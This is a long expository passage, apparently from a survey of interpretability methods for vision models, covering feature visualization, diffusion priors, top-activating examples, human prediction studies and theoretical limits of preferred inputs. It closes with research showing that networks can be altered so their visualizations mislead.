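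Sampling exactly from q_β is not feasible for photographs. Each time a diffusion model removes some noise, it also predicts the finished image. Exact guidance would use the average of exp(βs(x)) over every finished image that the current noisy one might become. Zhou and colleagues instead use the neuron's activation on the predicted image. If a noisy image could equally well become (1, 0) or (0, 1), the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5). The two-pixel unit's activation there is 0, although it would be 1 for either finished image. Their sampler also departs from exact guidance by turning the guidance off once the activation passes a set limit.

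### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the sampler on 100 DINOv3 features from a transcoder, a type of sparse autoencoder, so each feature can draw on many neurons. They compared the sampler with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which works through text prompts, and adjusted the methods to reach similar activations. They argue that a text prompt is a bottleneck because many features have no description in words.

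The table gives each rater's average score, from 1 to 4, for how clearly a method's images shared a concept.

| Rater | New method | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| Mean of the four people | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

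Zhou and colleagues report average human scores of 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, which match the scores of only the first three raters, apart from rounding. Every rater scored the new method highest, so the order of the methods is more certain than the size of the lead. The third rater gave MACO almost the lowest possible score, and without that rater the new method's lead over MACO would shrink from 0.86 to 0.30.

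It is also unclear which method the MACO scores measure. The appendix expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a search over pixels, but the paper it cites for the method has "magnitude constrained optimization" in its title. If the baseline did not fix the magnitudes, the comparison doesn't show how a diffusion model performs against Fel and colleagues' method.

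The evidence is weaker for single neurons. Zhou and colleagues used their sampler on 100 random neurons and 100 random features, with GPT-5.4 as the only rater. Neurons scored 2.24 on average and features 2.90. Only 28% of neurons passed a threshold of 2.5, compared with 74% of features. They conclude that neurons often mix several concepts and that interpreting them is less reliable.

Correct pictures of a neuron can get a low score, because raters were looking for a single shared concept. For example, four correct samples for the two-pixel unit might be two of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1). A rater could reasonably see no common pattern and give a low score, although together the samples describe the unit well.

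### Content that comes from the prior

The better a prior models photographs, the more it can add to an image by itself. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in an image synthesised to activate a lawn mower unit is stronger evidence that the unit responds to grass than grass in a real photograph would be. This inference is sound only if the search could just as easily have left the grass out. A generator trained on photographs may have learned that mowers stand on grass, in which case it will add grass whether or not the unit responds to it.

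The researchers tested whether their generator biases the pictures it makes. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. They altered the images by shuffling their quarters for one classifier, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring them for the third. They then used the same generator, trained on ordinary photographs, to make pictures for the classifiers' output units. Units for ordinary classes usually gave coherent objects with natural colours, while units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail.

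The result shows that a unit's response can outweigh the prior when the unit responds more strongly to unnatural images. It doesn't resolve the lawn mower case, where the grass may have little effect on the unit's activation. When adding or removing something hardly changes the activation, the prior determines whether it appears.

A second experiment examined why the generator often produced fragments instead of whole objects, such as patches of fur for dog classes. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the units had learned from varied photographs with few standard views. For each of five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", they moved the standard views into a new class, then trained a network on the new set of classes. Images generated for the standard-view units showed whole buses and cats, while those for the other units still showed fragments, so the prior had not forced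 every picture into a standard view.

Another experiment used the same generator with classifiers trained on different amounts of data. Classifiers trained on 10% and 25% of the data correctly classified 20.2% and 31.5% of new images, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained one. The pictures generated for these two weaker classifiers were recognisable but worse, so some of the quality must come from the classifier being studied.

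These three tests used output units, whose intended meaning is known. For hidden units in a scene classifier, Nguyen and colleagues compared the generated pictures with regions of real images that people had labelled, and the two generally agreed. But the generator rendered the faces of people and animals poorly, so its pictures could misrepresent a unit that detects faces.

A weak prior makes it easier to tell where an image's content came from. Yosinski and colleagues point to images of beetles whose structure extends over more than 100 pixels. Blurring and clipping contain no information about beetles, so that structure must have come from the classifier. The same beetle would be weaker evidence if the prior were a diffusion model, because the diffusion model could have supplied the structure.

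Zhou and colleagues' own experiments show how much the content can depend on something other than the feature. They added a second score f(x) to the guidance, measuring how well an image matches a description of a great white shark, so that the target became

p(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)).

As the match to the description increased, the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Zhou and colleagues use this to argue against mixing an outside goal into an interpretation. The result also bears on their own method, because multiplying p(x) by exp(ηf(x)) gives another prior. The same feature, at about the same activation, can therefore produce very different images under different priors.

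They also replaced the general diffusion model with one trained only on faces. One automatic quality score, QualiCLIP, fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but another, NRQM, fell by less than 1%. Both scores rate how good an image looks, without any information about the feature. The small drop in NRQM suggests that it would barely change if a prior gave a feature the wrong content.

But the prior does not completely control the result. For one feature, unguided samples from the diffusion model had an average activation near zero. Guiding samples to average activations of 6, 10 and 16 moved them steadily further from the unguided images, as measured by KID, a distance between two sets of images. Guidance therefore changed the samples substantially, but KID can't show which details the feature responds to.

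A higher activation does not guarantee a more readable picture. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its picture was. In the DINOv3 test, MACO's images had a slightly higher average activation than the new method's, 16.5 compared with 16.2, but every rater found them less clear. The activations were too similar for this comparison to establish a general rule.

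The most activating images may also show less of what a feature responds to. For one DINOv3 feature, moderately activating images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. As the activation rose, a tennis ball became the main subject and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the most activating images would probably describe the feature as a ball detector and miss that it also responds to the court.

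To check a doubtful detail, one can change it and run the forward computation again. Suppose an image has a third pixel that the two-pixel unit ignores but that nearly always matches the first pixel in natural images. A good prior will then produce (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and a viewer may conclude that the unit compares the middle pixel with both neighbours. Changing (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0) leaves the activation at 1, and so does changing (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1), so the third pixel's value came from the prior. For the lawn mower, one would replace the grass with gravel and see whether the activation falls.

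## Recording a unit's response to real inputs

One can study a unit by running the network on a large collection of photographs and recording the unit's activation on each. The photographs are real, so none of their details come from a prior, as they can in generated images. Recording activations requires no gradient, generator or backward rule, so the same methods work on any network and on living cells.

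### The images that activate a unit most

The simplest method is to sort the images by how strongly they activate the unit and display the top few, often nine. In a convolutional network, researchers usually treat a whole channel (one filter applied at every position) as the unit and average its activation over the positions. Some also display the images with the lowest activations for contrast.

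These examples can only show what the collection contains. For example, photographs in which light always falls from the left would show only half of what the two-pixel unit does. Rare patterns may also be missing by chance. If a pattern occurs once in a million photographs, a set of 50,000 has a 95% chance of lacking it, and a set of 1.3 million has a 27% chance. Missing rare patterns hardly matters for predicting the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs, but it matters much more for finding an unusual input that triggers the unit.

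### Covering part of an image

To find the part of a top example that matters, one can use occlusion, the test that Zeiler and Fergus ran with a grey square. Each region p gets a score:

D(p) = s(x) − s(x with region p covered).

Plotting D(p) at every position gives a heatmap. The method is slow because each position needs its own forward pass, and a 90 by 90 pixel square fits into a 224 by 224 pixel image in 135 × 135 = 18,225 positions. In practice, people move the square several pixels at a time.

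Occlusion fails when either of two regions is enough to activate the unit. For example, if a unit computes max(x₁, x₂) and the input is (1, 1), blacking out either pixel leaves the activation at 1, so the heatmap is blank, although blacking out both lowers the activation to 0. A method called RISE avoids this by covering many random combinations of regions and giving each pixel the average activation over the versions in which it stayed visible. If each pixel is independently visible half the time, both pixels score 1, while the average over all versions is 0.75.

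### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the human viewer with Broden, a dataset of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of many concepts. The method finds the region of each image where a unit is strongly active and measures how well these regions overlap with the pixels marked for each concept. A common measure is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers, which is 1 for a perfect match. The method labels the unit with the best-matching concept if the overlap exceeds a threshold.

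*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) points out that the method can only find concepts that someone has labelled. Suppose a dataset has separate, equally common labels for edges that are brighter on the left and edges that are brighter on the right. A unit like the two-pixel unit responds to both, so its overlap with either label is at most 0.5. With a single label for "edge", its overlap could reach 1. A low score may therefore mean that the dataset lacks a label for what the unit detects. The paper also objects that matching a labelled concept is not the same as being easy for people to understand.

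### Averaging inputs by response

Neuroscientists often show an animal random patterns and average the ones that came just before a cell fired. They call the result the spike-triggered average. An artificial unit has activations instead of spikes, so one weights each input by its activation and subtracts the ordinary average:

STA = Σ s(x)x / Σ s(x) − average of x.

Averaging inputs x, each weighted by the unit's response s(x), recovers a first-layer unit's filter w up to scale if the pixels are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Under these conditions, the average of s(x)x equals the average gradient of s. The gradient of a first-layer unit is always a multiple of w, so the average is too.

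The same fact explains why the method fails for the two-pixel unit. On symmetric data, its gradient is (1, −1) half the time and (−1, 1) the other half, so the average gradient is zero. If the four images (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common, the weighted and ordinary averages are both (0.5, 0.5), so their difference is a blank picture, (0, 0).

The covariance of the activating inputs shows structure that their average doesn't, as principal component analysis did for the clamped samples. The unit is active only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose variance is 0.5 along (1, −1)/√2 and 0 along (1, 1)/√2. Across all four images the variance is 0.25 in every direction, so the activating images have twice the usual variance along (1, −1) and none along (1, 1). This indicates that the unit responds to a difference between the two pixels, whichever is larger.

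The comparison with all images is essential because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each normally distributed with variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and we weight each image by the unit's activation.

| Direction | Variance among all images | Variance weighted by activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

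The activating images still vary most along (1, 1), the shared brightness that the unit ignores, so only the ratio of the two variances identifies the correct axis.

Correlation distorts the simple average too. A unit with the filter (1, 0) does not respond to the second pixel, but on these data its spike-triggered average is proportional to (1, 0.9), because a bright first pixel usually comes with a bright second one. Multiplying the average by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all images corrects this for normally distributed data. Neither correction is practical at the level of pixels for large photographs. For colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, the covariance matrix has about 24 billion entries, far too many to estimate reliably from any ordinary collection of images.

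### Measuring what leaves the response intact

The covariance for the two-pixel unit shows an invariance, since changing the common brightness leaves the activation the same. One can also test for a particular invariance directly by finding an input that activates the unit, changing it in a controlled way, and checking whether the unit stays active.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, turned this into a score. They set a threshold for each unit so that it "fires" on about 1% of random inputs. They then took inputs that activated the unit almost as much as possible and measured how often it fired on transformed versions of them. The score is

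S = L/G,

where L is the firing rate on the transformed inputs and G is the rate on random inputs. Dividing by G prevents a unit from scoring well just by being active all the time. With G at 1%, the highest possible score is 100.

For example, if both pixels vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the two-pixel unit fires on 1% of inputs with a threshold of 0.9, and the first-layer unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) fires on 1% with a threshold of about 0.86. Suppose both units are tested on (1, 0) and on the same input with its pixels swapped, (0, 1). The two-pixel unit fires on both and scores 100, while the first-layer unit fires only on (1, 0) and scores 50. The tests must include the swap because small, gradual changes to (1, 0) would never reveal that the two-pixel unit also responds to (0, 1).

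Goodfellow and colleagues used gratings and natural videos as inputs. Gratings, images of parallel light and dark bands, can be shifted or rotated by exact amounts. Natural videos contain more complicated changes, such as an object turning in depth. The transformed version of a video's image patch was the same patch up to five frames earlier or later, at 60 frames per second.

They first tested stacked autoencoders trained on 14 by 14 patches of natural images. After choosing the best settings for networks with one, two and three layers, they retrained each network 100 times. Deeper networks had higher average scores, and the difference was small but far too consistent to be chance. Deeper networks were slightly less invariant to shifts but more invariant to rotation. Regularisation had a larger effect than depth. In a separate experiment on single-layer networks, the score rose from 25.88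 without regularisation to 32.41 with the best combination of sparse activations and small weights.

The gains were larger in a convolutional deep belief net, which includes pooling units.

| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted gratings | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotated gratings | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Videos of shifts | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Videos of rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Because the units fire on 1% of random inputs, these scores can also be read as percentages. Second-layer units fired on about 95% of shifted gratings but only about 19% of video patches that showed rotation in depth, even though that test had the largest relative improvement. Pooling builds some invariance to shifts into the network, so the scores in the first row are weak evidence about learning. Each second-layer pooling unit also covers 31 by 31 pixels, compared with 11 by 11 in the first layer. The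 same movement replaces a smaller share of a larger window, which may account for part of the gain. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly warn against comparing these scores with those of the autoencoders, because the two networks' units cover areas of different sizes.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

A good explanation of a unit should help people predict the unit's behaviour on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to compare real examples with synthetic preferred inputs. They showed participants reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, usually nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one that activated the channel strongly, so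 guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, with 10 participants, accuracy was 92% with real references and 82% with synthetic ones. Synthetic images did help, since accuracy without references was close to chance. With real images, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with real images and 72% with synthetic ones. The advantage of real images is therefore well supported, but its size varied considerably, from 10 percentage points in the first experiment to 19 in the second. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing channels by hand for their clear pictures.

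Real references might have an unfair advantage because the new images were also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on real inputs, and that supporters of synthetic images claim these images show more precisely what a unit responds to. But the experiment can't show that participants found the cause of the activation. If a channel responds to lawn mowers, a participant who noticed only the grass in the real references would often choose correctly.

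### Predicting the effect of covering a region

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later addressed this objection by changing the images. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a different 90 by 90 pixel square covered. Covering one square lowered the channel's activation as much as possible, and covering the other lowered it as little as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the channel more. Someone who knows only that mowers and grass occur together can't tell whether covering the mower or the grass would lower the activation more.

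The study recruited 323 people online and compared five kinds of reference images. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with each of the alternatives, which included real images, a mixture of real and synthetic images, and real images blurred everywhere except in the most important region. Without references, participants reached 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% accuracy. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants.

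*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

By this measure, the synthetic images raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, out of a possible 40. People gained no advantage from seeing them instead of photographs, even though searching for an input should in theory separate causes from correlated content better than collecting photographs does. The task may understate what people understood, because a large square often covers several features at once. Accuracy was also higher when the effects of the two squares differed more.

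### Moderate activations

Both experiments tested extreme activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine image models and 767 units, with more than 1,900 participants. Real examples again helped more than synthetic ones for every model, and accuracy with real examples was around 80%. Larger models and larger training sets didn't make units easier to predict.

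The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models by keeping the same reference images but no longer taking the new photographs from the extremes. At the first level of difficulty, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of images did. Accuracy with real examples fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with real examples fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and units that were easy at the extremes were not always easy on the harder tasks.

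The harder test would be unfair if a unit did one thing at very high activations and something else at moderate ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the distributions of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images. This makes two distinct kinds of behaviour less likely, but doesn't rule them out, since images of different things can produce the same activation. Either way, a viewer can't tell from the top examples alone what the unit does on most images that activate it. An easy improvement is to show examples from several levels of activation.

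### Testing the test

Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. They repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. Participants should have been right half of the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues attribute this to the least activating references, which were still shown, so participants could reject the photograph that resembled them.

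In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 is about 26, which reverses their order. The finding does less to weaken the evidence that real examples help more than synthetic ones, because Borowski and colleagues also tested participants with a single strongly activating reference, which gave them nothing to use for elimination. Participants still scored higher with real images (73%) than with synthetic ones (about 65%).

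Colin and colleagues asked participants either to click where a unit would respond in a new photograph or to describe what it responds to, so that they couldn't answer by elimination. The study analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The units were features from sparse autoencoders, not single neurons. Each explanation combined a synthetic image, nine real examples and their heatmaps, so the study doesn't compare synthetic images with real ones. On a scale where 50 is chance, participants' clicks scored 86 for features of a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for those of DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Yet participants describing features were most confident about those of DINOv2, which suggests that people's confidence is poor evidence that they have understood a unit.

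Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look. An online companion to their paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows that the automatic score reproduces the 2023 ranking of the models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and, separately, whether they contain several distinct meanings. It checks these scores against people's judgements.

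Such scores make it feasible to examine every unit in a network, but they are limited by the examples they use. A unit whose top images all show dogs will get a high clarity score, even if it responds to something else at moderate activations.

### Declaring the population of inputs

Every method in this section depends on which inputs someone chose to record. Suppose we want to know whether the two-pixel unit responds to a bright first pixel. We compare its average activation on images where that pixel is 1 with its average on images where it is 0. If the second pixel is bright in a fraction q of both groups, the averages are 1 − q and q, so the difference is

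1 − 2q.

This value is 0.8 if the second pixel is bright in 10% of the images, 0 if it is bright in half of them, and −0.8 if it is bright in 90%. Depending on the images, the same unit appears to respond more when the first pixel is bright, equally whether it is bright or dark, or more when it is dark.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, therefore proposes that researchers treat a neuron's reading as a distribution over a population of inputs, and state what that population is. The method starts from a named concept and finds the neurons that respond to it. Wilam applied it to 188 elements of the programming language Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For the *for* loop, a program generates three sets of prompts:

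- Set A contains *for* loops.
- Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment or a variable name.
- Set C contains ordinary code.

The program varies the names, the length and the surrounding code at rates measured in about 253,000 Python files, and logs every choice. Each neuron's reading is its average activation on A minus its average on B, divided by σ₀, its usual spread on ordinary code. For example, a neuron that averages 4 on loops and 3.5 on other uses of "for", with a usual spread of 0.25, has a reading of 2. The usual spread depends on the kind of word and its position in the prompt, so Wilam measures it separately for 20 combinations of the two.

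To estimate the noise, Wilam generates sets A and B twice and compares the two lists of readings. The distance between them is

d = √(2(1 − cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between the lists. The typical cosine was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17. Other differences can then be expressed as multiples of d. When Wilam changed the proportions of the surrounding features, the readings typically moved by 2.34 times d. The choice of population therefore mattered more than chance variation in the prompts.

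Wilam also checked whether the neurons with the largest readings affect the model's predictions. Across 16 Python elements, setting the top 5% of neurons to zero typically worsened predictions by 0.40 nats more than doing the same to an equal number of random neurons. The effect exceeded the random-neuron average for 14 of the 16 elements. The top neurons for *for* loops overlapped by only about a quarter with those for the "for" in list comprehensions, which are a compact way to build lists. The top neurons from two independent samples of loop prompts overlapped by 87%.

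Correlated content remains a problem even with generated prompts. Sets A and B should contain the same kinds of surrounding code, but they differed by more than the intended limit for eight compound statements, including *for* loops. Correcting this changed the *for*-loop readings by 2.95 times d. The noise estimate is also somewhat too small, because both draws use the same eight basic forms of each element. Wilam has tested the method on only one model and one programming language, and the method can't discover a concept that nobody has named.

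Averaging each distribution can still hide what a unit does. When q is one half, the two-pixel unit's reading for a bright first pixel is 0, even though changing that pixel changes the activation in every image. The log of choices lets us recover this effect by grouping images by their second pixel. A bright first pixel raises the activation by 1 when the second pixel is dark and lowers it by 1 when the second pixel is bright.

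## When a preferred input fails to show what a unit computes

Someone who sees that a unit's preferred input contains dog faces, and concludes that the unit detects dog faces, relies on four premises:

1. The unit has one dominant kind of preferred input.
2. The unit's behaviour at its highest activations represents its behaviour on ordinary inputs.
3. The picture reflects the unit and not the method that produced it.
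4. The single unit is a meaningful part of the network's computation.

The conclusion needs all four, and there is evidence against each of them.

### Several preferred inputs for one unit

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls a unit multifaceted if it responds to several different kinds of image. Its main example is the output unit for "grocery store" in the classifier CaffeNet. This unit has to respond to photographs of rows of fruit, of a cashier at a till and of the shopfront seen from the car park. An ordinary search for its preferred input tends to produce an image that mixes colours and fragments from several kinds of photograph.

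Their remedy changes only where the search starts:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and compute each image's 4,096 activations in a late layer.
2. Use these activations to arrange the images on a flat map, with similar images close together.
3. Divide the map into 10 clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start one search from each average.

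For the grocery-store unit, this produced separate pictures of different kinds of produce, of a scene with a cashier, and of the front of a shop. The network gave some of these pictures a higher probability of being "custard apple" or "fig" than "grocery store". For the two-pixel unit, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would form two clusters and lead to two pictures. Averaging over both clusters would instead give (0.5, 0.5), where the search gets stuck.

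For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues started from the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. The pictures of a given unit hardly differed in the first two layers. From the third layer up, they differed increasingly, first in rotation and colour and later in the number and type of objects. The researchers' hand-picked examples show that multifaceted hidden units exist, but not how common they are.

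Starting from averaged photographs may reveal peaks in a unit's activation that Erhan and colleagues missed by starting from noise, but very different starting images can still lead to similar pictures. For one hidden unit, searches that started from pictures of a white photocopier and a truck both produced something like a yellow dog.

The method can also find too many facets, because the clusters come from the images rather than the unit. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ignores a third pixel, which is bright in half of the images. Clustering might separate (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 1). The third pixel doesn't affect the unit's output, so the search would leave it unchanged and return two pictures of a unit with only one preferred pattern. The user also has to choose the number of clusters, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how to find the true number of facets.

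The facets of the grocery-store unit at least belong to one concept. A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated things, but it can be hard to tell whether things are unrelated. The picture produced for one hidden unit in CaffeNet looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated the unit most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. The unit could be a mixture of four detectors or a single detector of "something underwater". Tracing its responses back with deconvolution and relevance propagation didn't settle the question.

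When a unit has several preferred inputs, the problem is the easiest of these to fix, because one can show several pictures. One can find them by clustering, by searching for activating inputs that differ from each other, as Ding and colleagues did for mouse neurons, or by sampling from a distribution of activating images.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images

Even a complete set of preferred inputs describes only the unit's highest activations. To measure how much those activations matter to the network, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of the classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 validation images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each image activated the channel, and calculated what share of the total effect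 came from the highest-ranked images.

| Images included, starting with the most activating | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 images have about 7.6 times the effect of 100 average images, so they are a sensible place to begin. But they account for only 1.5% of the total effect. The total adds up the sizes of all the effects, so thousands of slight changes can outweigh a few decisive ones. Counting only the cases where a unit changes the network's answer might therefore give a different result.

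A unit's lower activations would matter less if they came from weaker versions of whatever activates it most. This was roughly true of one channel in the last block, which responded to birds throughout, though to different kinds at different levels. But channel 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a search for the input that maximizes its activation would not reveal its response to the animals.

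Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations:

predicted activation = w₁ P(concept 1 | x) + w₂ P(concept 2 | x) + ….

Each P is the probability that the concept is present in image x, taken from human labels or from a model trained to match images with text. The sum contains at most 10 concepts. To test a description, the researchers had a different image-text model predict the unit's activations from it, then replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those of earlier methods.

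A weighted sum can still fail if the right concept is missing. Suppose the only concepts available for the two-pixel unit are "first pixel bright" and "second pixel bright", and the images (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common. The least-squares fit without a constant term gives each concept a weight of 1/3. The weighted sum predicts the highest activation, 2/3, for (1, 1), where the unit is off. Adding the concept "the pixels differ" would make the description exact.

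### Synthetic images take a different route

A synthetic preferred input differs from ordinary images in more than how strongly it activates the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes such images in the same way as the photographs they are supposed to explain. They used output units of InceptionV1 because the class each one represents is known. If an image made for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

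In each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images and averaged it over three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class
- photographs of two different classes
- a photograph and a synthetic picture of the same class.

They then rescaled the results so that pairs of the same class scored 1 and pairs of different classes scored 0. Photographs paired with synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. Before that rise, a synthetic cat picture resembled cat photographs about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza did.

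Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in low-level features in the early layers is harmless, since synthetic pictures have unnatural colours and textures. But the mismatch extends into layers that other researchers have described as detecting parts of objects. The rise in the late layers is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the search directly increases the class unit's activation and may pull the layers just below along with it.

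Because the test compares whole layers, a picture without a natural background could score low even if it correctly shows a cat, since the units that respond to grass or sky would be inactive. The test also covers only output units and one standard method of visualisation. Pictures made with a diffusion model, which look much more like photographs, might score higher. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the test on every new method, but say that passing it would not prove a method trustworthy.

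### What a maximum can identify

However good the pictures are, the maximum of a function contains little information about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues make this precise for units whose inputs and activations lie between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect search that finds an input with the lowest activation, an input with the highest, and both activation values. The user then has to predict the activation f(x) for a new input x.

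If we guess that a unit's value on any input is halfway between its lowest and highest values, we are never wrong by more than half its range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no rule for predicting the value from the pictures that produce the lowest and highest values can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same two pictures and the same lowest and highest values on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input.

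Suppose the search on the two-pixel unit returns (0, 0) with activation 0 and (1, 0) with activation 1. These results are correct for both |x₁ − x₂| and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the input (0, 1), the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0, so any prediction for that input is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

It doesn't help much to know what kind of function the unit computes. The table gives the results for three increasingly modest goals.

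| What the user knows about the unit | Predict f(x) exactly | Predict f(x) approximately | Tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It belongs to a trained neural network | No | No | No |
| It is linear in pieces, as in a ReLU network | No | No | No |
| It never decreases when an input increases | No | No | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance | No | No | Only if L is small |
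| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limit on the rate of change, L, guarantees a high activation only near the peak. If a unit's range is 1 and L is 2, its activation stays above 0.5 within 0.25 of the peak. In a 784-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.009 is enough to cover that distance.

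A first-layer filter determines its unit's response, but the unit's preferred input may not identify the filter when each pixel is limited to the range from 0 to 1. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), yet on (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. If the length of the input is fixed at ρ instead, the maximum lies at ρw/||w||, which gives the direction of the weights w. The highest and lowest values, b + ρ||w|| and b − ρ||w||, give the size of the weights and the bias b. Together, these determine the weighted sum, whatever the number of inputs. In higher layers, where units compute nonlinear functions, a peak leaves most of the function undetermined even when the input length is fixed.

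These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a guarantee, but the pictures can still be useful and did help people predict extreme activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, such as real images that activate the unit. For stronger guarantees, they suggest building networks with a more restricted structure, such as ones closer to linear.

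### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

The method used to make a picture of what a unit computes can add content that doesn't come from the unit. An image prior can add grass around a lawn mower, and guided backpropagation can largely reproduce the input image. Someone with access to the network can exploit this to make a unit's picture show something unrelated to what the unit does.

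A search for a preferred input passes through images that the network never meets in normal use, and a network can behave one way on those images and another way on photographs. To illustrate, add a third term to the two-pixel unit:

y = |x₁ − x₂| + 10 ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

Real pixels are never negative, so the new term is always 0 on real images and the unit behaves as before. But among all inputs of length 1, the highest activation is now at about (−0.63, −0.77). This input is an almost uniform dark patch that barely shows the difference the unit detects. Restricting the search to real pixel values would solve the problem here, but not in a large network, where many unnatural images have valid pixel values.

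Geirhos and colleagues altered two networks on this principle. In InceptionV1, they added a component that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures and makes the output units respond differently to the two. This let them replace every output unit's preferred-input picture with that of a different unit, or with a picture of the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they added units that stay off on natural images, which made the preferred-input pictures of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

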